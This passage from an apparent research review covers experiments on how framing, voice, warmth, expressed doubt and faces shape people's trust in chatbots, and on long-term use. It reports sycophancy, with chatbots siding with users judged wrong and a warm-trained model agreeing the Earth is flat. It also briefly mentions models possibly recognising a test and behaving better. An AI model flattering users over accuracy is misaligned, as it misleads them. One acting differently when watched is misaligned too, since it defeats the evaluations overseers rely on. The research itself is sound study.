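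The tasks should also be real where possible. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer Claude models attacked less because they were better behaved or because they had recognised the test. A user who sets a trap for her chatbot has the same problem, and may learn more from reviewing the work it has already done for her.

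## Calling AI a machine, a tool or a companion

Users have usually heard a chatbot described as a machine, a tool or a companion before they have seen enough of its work to judge it. Replika's makers advertise it as "the AI companion who cares", Grammarly's website advertises faster and clearer writing, and a *New York Times* article called language models "prediction machines". Such descriptions are easy to change, so it would be useful to know whether any of them helps people predict what an AI will do.

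In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned descriptions like these into short videos and tested them in two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their main analyses in advance.

### What the videos changed

In November 2024 the researchers recruited 470 American adults with little technical knowledge. A quarter watched no video and the rest watched one of three, each less than five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation that language models learn from enormous amounts of text, but the main part differed:

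- The machine video explained that a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one of the likeliest.
- The tool video listed uses, such as summarising text and preparing for interviews, and advised viewers to be specific and to try again if they didn't like an answer.
- The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

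Chen and colleagues based the three videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The machine video fits the physical stance only loosely, because it describes what the program does and leaves out the hardware. A viewer who used it to make predictions would be taking the design stance.

Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. On a seven-point scale, the companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Its ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00, compared with 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15, compared with 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. Still, the companion group's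 average for emotions was near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers did not come away thinking that chatbots have rich feelings.

When asked whether they trusted the results from language models, the companion group averaged lowest, at 4.31, and the tool group highest, at 4.77. The description that most suggested a mind therefore produced the lowest trust, although people often worry that seeing a mind in an AI leads straight to trusting its answers.

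One possible reason is that people associate being human-like with kindness more than with skill. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the public's own metaphors for AI, found that more human-like metaphors tended to imply slightly more warmth but no more competence. Another possibility is that the tool video raised trust through its practical advice rather than by calling AI a tool. Its viewers were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39, compared with 4.70). Nobody in this experiment used a language model, so the results can't show whether 4.31 or 4.77 was closer to the trust these systems deserved.

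### Answers that contradict themselves

In the second experiment, in August 2025, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, then answered eight hard questions with two options each, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Each question came with a paragraph for them to judge, attributed to "Theta", a fictitious AI whose answers GPT-4o had written beforehand.

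Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, Theta correctly answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then stated that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, then mentioned tour companies that offer dives.

Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. It matched 76% of the time in the group that saw no video, 75% in the machine group, 74% in the tool group and 77% in the companion group. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

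The groups did differ in which answers they followed. Across all participants, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones. For the machine group, the figures were 87% and 57%. The overall figures include the machine group, so the other three groups must have averaged roughly 84% and 64%. That is a gap of about 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for the machine group.

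An overall average can't show this kind of difference. Suppose half of an AI's answers are coherent and half are contradictory. One person follows 75% of each kind, while another follows 95% of the coherent answers and 55% of the contradictory ones. Both follow 75% overall, but only the second person uses what the AI wrote to decide when to follow it, as discrimination requires. The machine video seems to have increased this selectivity, perhaps because someone who has just learned that a model picks one likely word after another is less surprised when it contradicts itself.

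However, being selective about which answers to rely on helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the sign they use is related to error. In this experiment, Theta's contradictory and consistent answers were each right half the time, so noticing contradictions could not help participants choose the right option. Participants were correct about 45% of the time with either kind of answer.

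Participants did slightly worse than chance, partly because they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Many of them probably already believed the wrong answer, for instance that more people have been to the moon, so some of this agreement wasn't reliance on Theta.

Outside the laboratory, an answer that contradicts itself probably is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI got 800 of 1,000 such questions right, and contradicted itself in 40 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. People with the machine group's habits would follow 684 right answers and 150 wrong ones, and be correct on 73% of the questions. People with the other groups' habits would follow 664 and 152, and be correct on 71%. Both would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would be correct on 80%.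 Spotting contradictions does help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but with a fairly reliable AI it is of little benefit to someone who also rejects many good answers.

Companion messages may still affect reliance, even though the overall average was flat. Participants who rated language models' cognitive ability higher agreed with Theta more often, while the emotions they attributed to the models made no detectable difference. For someone who would otherwise agree 75% of the time, an extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with agreeing about 78% of the time. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by only half a point in the first experiment. If the link is causal, the video should have raised agreement by about 1.5 percentage points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

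Using Theta, a poor AI, for a few minutes also undid much of the companion video's effect. Among people who had watched the video, those asked before they saw Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive abilities at 5.83, and those asked afterwards rated them at 5.41.

The study's design limits how far these results apply to ordinary use. The researchers excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, and they measured the effect of one video straight after people watched it. Participants couldn't reply to Theta. When the researchers asked what they would like to ask it next, people wrote a question after 43% of the contradictory answers and 22% of the consistent ones. In a real conversation they could have sent those questions, and the replies might have cleared things up or misled them further.

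### Pitches, motives and metaphors

Other experiments have varied how AI is described, but most measured only how people felt about it. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues wrote two short pitches for each of 16 imaginary products, including a legal adviser, an email assistant and a system of security drones. One pitch described the product in human terms and the other didn't. The email assistant, for example, ran on "artificial intelligence" in one pitch and "automatic pattern matching" in the other. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, saw two products at a time, one described each way, and chose between them.

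When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the one described in human terms 51% of the time, not significantly different from half. The wording mattered more for some products than others. People preferred human terms for personal assistants in both rounds of the study, but preferred the plainer wording for drones in the first round. Many disliked both options and picked the one that could do less damage, so choosing a product didn't always mean trusting it.

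Inie and colleagues also asked which product would give better output. This is close to asking for a prediction, but the products didn't exist, so no answer could be right or wrong. Some of the comments do contain mistakes, though. One participant expected a legal product to be more accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". Another trusted the pattern-matching email assistant with data "more than any AI", without realising that it was an AI. Removing human terms can therefore also create false expectations.

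A description can also concern an AI's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each participant that a mental-health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA. Among those told that it was caring, 88% believed what they were told, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The caring group also rated its advice as more effective, but nobody checked whether the advice was good.

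In this experiment, unlike with Theta's fixed answers, people's beliefs about the chatbot could change how it replied. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, which made its replies more positive, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. A user who expects warmth may therefore get it partly because she expected it. Her prediction about her own conversation would be accurate, but she would be wrong to assume that the chatbot will be as warm to a colleague who suspects it of manipulation.

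Warnings may also have less effect than praise. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people given a fake AI system worked faster and better even after the researchers told them it would perform poorly. The experiment measured the participants' own performance. It could not test how well they predicted the system's performance, because the system was fake.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) came closer to comparing expectations with results in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They told participants that a travel-booking bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. In fact, trained human workers wrote all the replies, without knowing which description each participant had seen. Participants rated on a five-point scale how easy to use and how useful they expected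 the bot to be, then rated it again after using it.

| Metaphor | Expected usability | Usability after use | Gap | Willingness to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler or teenager | 2.41 | 4.02 | 1.61 | 4.25 |
| Executive or professional | 3.10 | 3.58 | 0.48 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that designers should be careful about promising competence, because people liked the bot more when it exceeded their expectations. But the people who liked the bot most had also made the worst predictions about it, while those who expected a professional came much closer to their own later judgement. That judgement is not an objective measure, since the metaphor influenced it too. The result also depends on the bot having had a human's abilities. If it had been as limited as most chatbots were in 2020, expecting a toddler might have been more accurate.

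Few studies measure whether what people accept from an AI is correct. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave health workers both correct and incorrect advice from chatbots with different social roles. In one type of task, workers failed to tell the two apart when the chatbot was presented as a friend, following 90% of its incorrect advice and a smaller share of its correct advice. The role was part of the chatbot itself, so the result doesn't show what effect a description alone would have. One of the few experiments on descriptions that compared people's choices with a correct answer found that labelling an AI a "black box" improved how people divided maths problems between humans and the AI.

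### A person that is not a human

All the person-like descriptions in these experiments encourage people to imagine a human being. Khadpe and colleagues' metaphors range from a toddler to a professional, and the narrator of the companion video says language models have empathy and compassion. The video therefore presents AI both as a companion and as humanlike, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

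Animism doesn't require giving things a human psychology. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can treat even a machine as alive without doing so. Hallowell's Ojibwe friends were wary of every person they dealt with, so the idea of an AI companion as a close friend who truly cares would have been largely unfamiliar to them.

There seems to be no experiment in which people are asked to think of an AI as a person but not a human, and are then scored on their predictions about it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this way of thinking about AI in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as able to govern itself, able to feel, both or neither. An AI could have either ability without resembling a human. Describing it as able to feel did more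 to make people see a mind in it and give it moral consideration, while describing it as self-governing did more to make AI seem threatening. However, the experiments measured attitudes and perceptions, not predictions of what the AI would do. Designers have also used animals as metaphors for AI, such as Duolingo's owl, which *Conversational Crowdsensing* (2024) mentions, but learners may still see an owl that teaches Spanish as a human teacher.

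A direct test would have to account for the useful information that a good description of a non-human person contains. Suppose one group reads that an AI is someone to get to know through its conduct, and that it may find hard what people find easy. If this group predicts the AI's failures better than a group that saw the companion video, the warning about difficulty might explain the whole difference. The researchers would need a third group to read the same warning about a computer program. There would be evidence that thinking of the AI as a person had helped only if the first group still predicted better than this third group.

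## What human-like speech and warmth do to trust

Users encounter descriptions like those in the videos outside the conversation, but a chatbot's own replies also contain human-like cues. The chatbot may speak aloud, call itself "I", express doubt or answer with enthusiasm. Designers can add or remove most of these cues without changing how often the chatbot is right.

An experiment can show that people trust an AI too much only if some of the AI's answers are wrong. One of the largest experiments on human-like speech used only correct answers, so it could not test for this.

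### A voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,165 American adults put ready-made questions to a simulated language model. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest.

Participants who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall and were no less inclined to check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate but made answers about careers seem less accurate.

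*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the ratings of 1,485 of these people to compare four generations, from Gen Z (aged 18 to 26) to Baby Boomers (58 to 77). Each participant had asked 20 questions about cooking, travel, careers, health disorders and medication, such as whether someone already taking Tylenol should take Topamax. After each answer, they rated its accuracy on a four-point scale and said whether they would check it with another source.

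The voice had the same effects in all four generations, but they were small. It added less than a point on a measure of human-likeness that went up to 25. This time the word "I" had no effect, even for medication and careers, so the earlier results on those subjects may depend on how the team analysed the data. Participants may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase that came up 20 times.

Gen Z gave the system the lowest ratings for human-likeness and trustworthiness, and doubted its answers most. Baby Boomers gave it above-average ratings for human-likeness but below-average ratings for the accuracy of its answers. So people can see an AI as human-like without believing it more.

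In the 2024 analysis, people who saw the system as more human-like also trusted it more. The questionnaire partly guarantees this link, because participants rated how competent the system seemed as one of the five items in the human-likeness score. When Cohn and colleagues analysed the five ratings separately, they found that the voice made the system seem more competent and more human-like, but not more conscious. Neither difference remained significant once they controlled for education, race and gender.

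As far as the researchers knew, all 20 answers were accurate, so "completely accurate" was always the right rating, and the voice moved people towards it. Gen Z did worst by that standard, although their doubts might have helped them if some answers had been false. The experiment shows that a voice can raise trust slightly, but without answers known to be false, it couldn't test whether a voice makes people trust too much.

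Older participants said they would be more likely to check answers about health and medication, and less likely to check those about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people are more likely to have health disorders and take several medicines. If so, a wrong answer about medication could harm them more, so they would have good reason to check it even if they expected no more errors than younger people did.

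Researchers reported similar effects long before people talked to language models. In a 2014 driving experiment that Cohn and colleagues describe, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. The researchers varied these human features but not how well the car drove, so this result is also only about trust.

A 2018 investment game cited in *Believing Anthropomorphism* varied both the system's accent and its returns. People invested more in a system with a standard southern British accent than in systems with regional accents, but only when the system paid good returns.

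### Saying "I'm not sure"

An admission of doubt sounds human too, but unlike a voice, it can tell the user something about the particular answer it comes with.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some.

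Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. This is some reason to prefer the first person, but not a strong one, because the difference between the two sets of effects may not itself be significant. If the difference is real, it may be because "I'm not sure" casts doubt on the answer given, while "It's not clear" could mean that doctors themselves don't know.

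Kim and colleagues found that doubt helped in a setting where people relied on the AI too much. According to *The Decision to Verify*, participants who had the AI's help checked other sources less and did worse than those who answered without it. If the AI had been right almost every time, the same drop in agreement with it would probably have made people less accurate.

Whether a chatbot's expressions of doubt improve users' predictions depends on which answers they accompany. Imagine a chatbot that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and begins 30 of its 100 answers with "I'm not sure". A user gives the plain answers an 85% chance of being right and the hesitant ones 35%, so her average estimate is the correct 70%. The table shows her Brier score (lower is better) in two cases.

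| Where "I'm not sure" appears | Plain answers right | Hesitant answers right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on wrong answers | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.15 |
| At random | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0.26 |

If she ignored the phrase and said 70% every time, she would score 0.21 in both cases. Taking the chatbot's expressions of doubt as seriously as a colleague's improves her predictions in the first case and makes them worse in the second. She can't tell which case she is in from the wording, so she has to track how often the hesitant answers are wrong.

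Models often have information that could make phrases like "I'm not sure" useful. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than users did. A chatbot would pass on some of that information if it said "I'm not sure" when its internal probability was low, but not if it said so to sound modest.

### What makes an AI seem human and what makes people trust it

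Psychologists often divide people's impressions of one another into warmth (how friendly someone seems) and competence (how capable they seem). They also distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what another person feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). A chatbot shows cognitive empathy if it recognises that a user is worried about an exam, and imitates affective empathy if it tells her that it feels anxious too.

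Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy shown by a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The 115 participants, mostly of student age, each had 18 exchanges with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied the two kinds of empathy in the same way. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

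| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence increased people's trust in the chatbot the most, while warmth had the largest effect on how human it seemed. Affective empathy also made it seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. Cognitive empathy raised trust a little, perhaps because it is partly a form of competence. A chatbot that works out what is troubling a user has shown some ability and is more likely to give her a relevant answer.

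People's response depended more on how intelligent the AI seemed than on whether it seemed to feel anything, as it did with Theta, the fictitious AI that often contradicted itself. Someone may believe that a chatbot cares about her without trusting its arithmetic.

Trusting a chatbot more when it seems competent isn't overtrust if it really is competent. Kadambi and colleagues varied competence by instructing the chatbot how to behave, not by setting how many of its answers were right. If the chatbot gave worse answers when told to show minimal competence, people had good reason to trust it less. If it only sounded less capable, they were responding to its manner. The trust ratings don't show which of these happened, so they don't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much.

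The effect may also depend on how much users know about the subject. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people a financial adviser with a more or less human-like design. Among participants who knew little about finance, those who saw the adviser as more human-like had more confidence in its competence, and so saw less risk in following its recommendation. Among participants who knew a lot about finance, the adviser's human-likeness went with seeing more risk. The researchers varied the adviser's design but not the quality of its advice, so the experiment can't show which group judged the risk better. If the advice had been bad, a human-like design would have reassured the people least able to notice.

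### Whether a friendly chatbot stops people checking

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne tested a chatbot's warmth with both right and wrong answers. Their 199 participants answered six hard factual questions, each shown with the chatbot's answer. Everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers chose at random which questions the chatbot got wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot suggested either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants.

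One group used a neutral chatbot. The other saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Warmth did not measurably change whether people checked other sources. Their own habits mattered far more. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check.

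But warmth did make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. It roughly doubled the odds, so someone who would otherwise accept a wrong answer 60% of the time would accept it 75% of the time. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance by nudging people towards the chatbot's answer when they are uncertain.

The results for right answers make this conclusion less secure. Warmth raised the odds of accepting right answers by a factor of about 1.9, nearly as much as for wrong answers, but this effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057, compared with 0.030). The simplest reading is that warmth made people slightly more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot told them. They would then rely on it more but be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Since half the answers were right, the gains and losses largely cancelled out, and warmth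 had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

The chatbots' styles also differed less than the labels "warm" and "neutral" imply. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 on a seven-point scale of warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the neutral chatbot somewhat warm.

Yazan and colleagues think warmth influenced people without their noticing, partly because only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. But people may leave out things they noticed, and four of the seven counted the chatbot's warmth against it. One complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

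An experiment by Takayanagi and others, cited by Yazan and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that an AI's manner can mislead people. Participants trusted an outgoing AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. Training a model to be warm can also make its answers worse, but in Yazan's experiment the researchers fixed the chatbot's first answer to each question in advance.

In the same experiment, participants made something close to a prediction by rating, after each question, how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. They agreed with the chatbot less on questions they thought were hard for it, which helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. Overall, they were slightly less accurate on these questions. Because they gave the ratings after answering, some may have called a question hard only because they had already decided that the chatbot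 was wrong. Even so, their ratings were a poor guide to when it had failed.

### Faces, names and a conversational tone

Companies can also give an AI a face and a name. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with panels of three AI advisers. Participants on a Japanese crowdsourcing site read short profiles and guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They then read the three advisers' predictions and reasons and gave a final answer.

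One group saw three plain AI advisers. The other saw advisers with photographs of human faces, personal names and a conversational tone, and a separate check confirmed that these seemed to have more personality and intentions of their own. In both groups, every adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so the advice was wrong often enough to show whether people followed bad advice as well as good.

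| Task | Switched to correct advice: plain AIs | Switched to correct advice: human-like AIs | Kept a correct answer: plain AIs | Kept a correct answer: human-like AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65% | 64% | 38% | 43% |
| Reoffending | 43% | 46% | 68% | 74% |
| Dating | 48% | 55% | 58% | 56% |

None of these differences was significant, and the human-like advisers made no significant difference to how many final answers were right. In the dating task, people found the human-like advisers more useful, but didn't follow them significantly more. When rating whether the advisers would help them complete tasks with less effort, they gave the human-like ones 4.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.30 for the plain ones.

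This is weak evidence that faces and names never matter. Each group had only about 30 people per task, and people varied so much that the experiment would usually have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Tsuchiya and Baba also took the comparison group from one of their earlier studies instead of recruiting both groups together. The experiment would probably have detected a large effect, but not one as small as the effect of the voice in Cohn's experiment.

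Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more than whether they had faces. In the income task with three plain AIs, people who started with a different answer switched to the majority's 84% of the time when all three agreed and 44% of the time when one dissented. When the majority was wrong, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers agreed and 60% of the time when one adviser sided with them.

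Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the advisers were right more often when they agreed. But they were all simple prediction programs that the researchers had built from the same 500 cases. Three human advisers who agree may have reached the same view through different experience, which would make their agreement stronger evidence. Someone who treats three AIs like three colleagues may put too much weight on their agreement, even if none of the AIs has a face or a name.

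## How judgement changes over a long relationship with an AI

In a single session, a chatbot's warm style made people somewhat more likely to accept what it told them. Over months of nightly conversations, a user also tells the chatbot a great deal about herself, which can change the answers she gets.

Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister. She might ask a search engine how to end a family argument. But she tells a chatbot she treats as a confidant that her sister has always been selfish, that she feels awful, and that she is thinking of skipping her sister's wedding. The chatbot's reply then depends on her side of the story, her mood and the answer she hopes for.

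If a chatbot tends to approve of what users want, its approval is weak evidence that a plan is good. Suppose half of users' plans are good. If the chatbot approves 80% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 73%. If users have revealed what they want, and the chatbot therefore approves 90% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance only to 53%.

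The user's evidence about the chatbot also gets weaker. If her opinions are right 70% of the time and the chatbot always agrees with them, it will seem right to her every time. She could ask whether it would tell her if she were wrong, but a chatbot that always agrees with her will say yes whether or not it would. If its agreement makes her feel understood, she may confide in it more, and its replies may then fit her views even more closely.

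### How agreement misleads a rational user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that it can mislead people who aren't looking to be told they are right. They assume a user who updates her beliefs perfectly but wrongly thinks the chatbot picks its examples regardless of her opinion.

Suppose 100 users are trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. They think "even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two" are equally likely. One in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. Half the users tell the chatbot the first guess and half the second, and it gives each user another sequence that fits their guess.

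All 50 people who guessed "going up by two" see a sequence like 8-10-12, and so do 5 of the others. By Bayes' rule, these 55 should now be 91% sure that the numbers go up by two. The other 45 see a sequence like 4-20-8 and rule that out. Everyone is now much surer than before, but the group as a whole has learned nothing, because its average belief in "going up by two" is still 50% whichever rule is true.

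Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. If *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ is what users knew at the start and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example, then on average

P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = P(*h* | *d*₀)

A chatbot that drew its examples from the true rule would move users towards the truth instead.

One experiment tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds with GPT-5.1 to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each round, participants guessed the rule, said how sure they were, and then saw another sequence.

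| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers chosen without regard to the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no special instructions did worst, and it raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. Sequences that contradicted a participant's guess helped less than unrelated ones, perhaps because a sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "going up by the same amount". Participants could only respond to the sequences they were given, but someone using a chatbot at home can look for evidence elsewhere.

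### Training a model to be warm

A model can become more sycophantic even when nobody trains it to agree. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

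The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, which is below the 10 to 30 points given in the same paper's abstract. The researchers also added a sentence to the questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down, to test whether the gap would change.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
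|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

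The warmth itself seems to cause the increase in errors, because when the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, error rates stayed about the same or fell. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would miss the problem.

A user who checks a warm chatbot with a few neutral questions on a good day could expect too much of it when she is miserable and asks about a symptom. However, telling the chatbot that she feels close to it might do no harm, since expressions of closeness did not significantly change the gap. The mood and beliefs she reveals seem to matter more.

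The sad remarks and false beliefs were stock sentences added to quiz questions, and real conversations may rarely combine all three. Companies may also have better ways to make a model warm. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed models to be warm, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### Whether people notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them

Ordinary chatbots already agree with users more than other people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. The study also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

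In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot treated half the participants' actions as justified and the other half's as unjustified. After eight exchanges, those with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

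Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair". In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether their chatbot had approved or disapproved. Both chatbots had been told in advance which side to take, so neither was objective, and these users could not tell from one conversation that the verdict had little to do with their story.

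People may also misjudge which chatbots are biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. It also reports that the one-sided facts in sycophantic replies made people more certain and their views more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So a user who learns to discount compliments may still accept one-sided facts.

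Some users recognise the difference and choose agreement anyway. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Someone who wants comfort can reasonably prefer the agreeable chatbot, but she makes a mistake if she takes the comfort as a sign that the advice is good.

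### What weeks of conversation change

Two long trials show how attachment grows, but they reveal less about judgement. In the larger one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025: *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers made five versions of a Llama model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, expressed emotions and seemed to want a relationship with the user.

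On 100-point scales, people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood than people who used the distant versions. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but enjoyed the conversations less over time. They found their chatbot 11 points more engaging than the other group did in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from their chatbot while liking it less.

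Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting, and the most intense version put some people off. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, even though doing so took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were half as high among people in a separate study who had talked to it just once, which suggests that politeness alone may not explain the goodbyes.

On a scale from tool to friend, participants on average saw their chatbot as more of a tool, but those with the relationship-seeking versions placed it 14 points closer to "friend" than the other group did. They were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, though they rated the chatbot no more helpful.

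The clearest mistake concerned memory. Half of the participants had a chatbot that could access their earlier conversations. People could generally tell which kind they had, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. But when the chatbot had no access, people with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalised than people with other versions did. A user who mistakes warmth for memory may expect a chatbot to act next week on something she told it today.

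In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, 1,364 Americans either had no chatbot or held 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging one. Most topics involved doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no record of earlier conversations. By the end, they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

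They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice, which suggests more reliance. But they were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral chatbot, and no less willing to admit they might be wrong. This makes the results on certainty from single conversations harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference they found may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves.

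In a separate study of 592 participants, those who had just discussed a problem with an agreeable chatbot expected to need a little more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem. Nobody recorded how conversations with those people went, so the expectations may have been right or wrong. Neither trial tested how accurately participants could predict the AI's behaviour.

### Learning from results

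*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared what people expected from AI with what it did. Across two experiments, 675 participants played a game in which they could gain by trusting.

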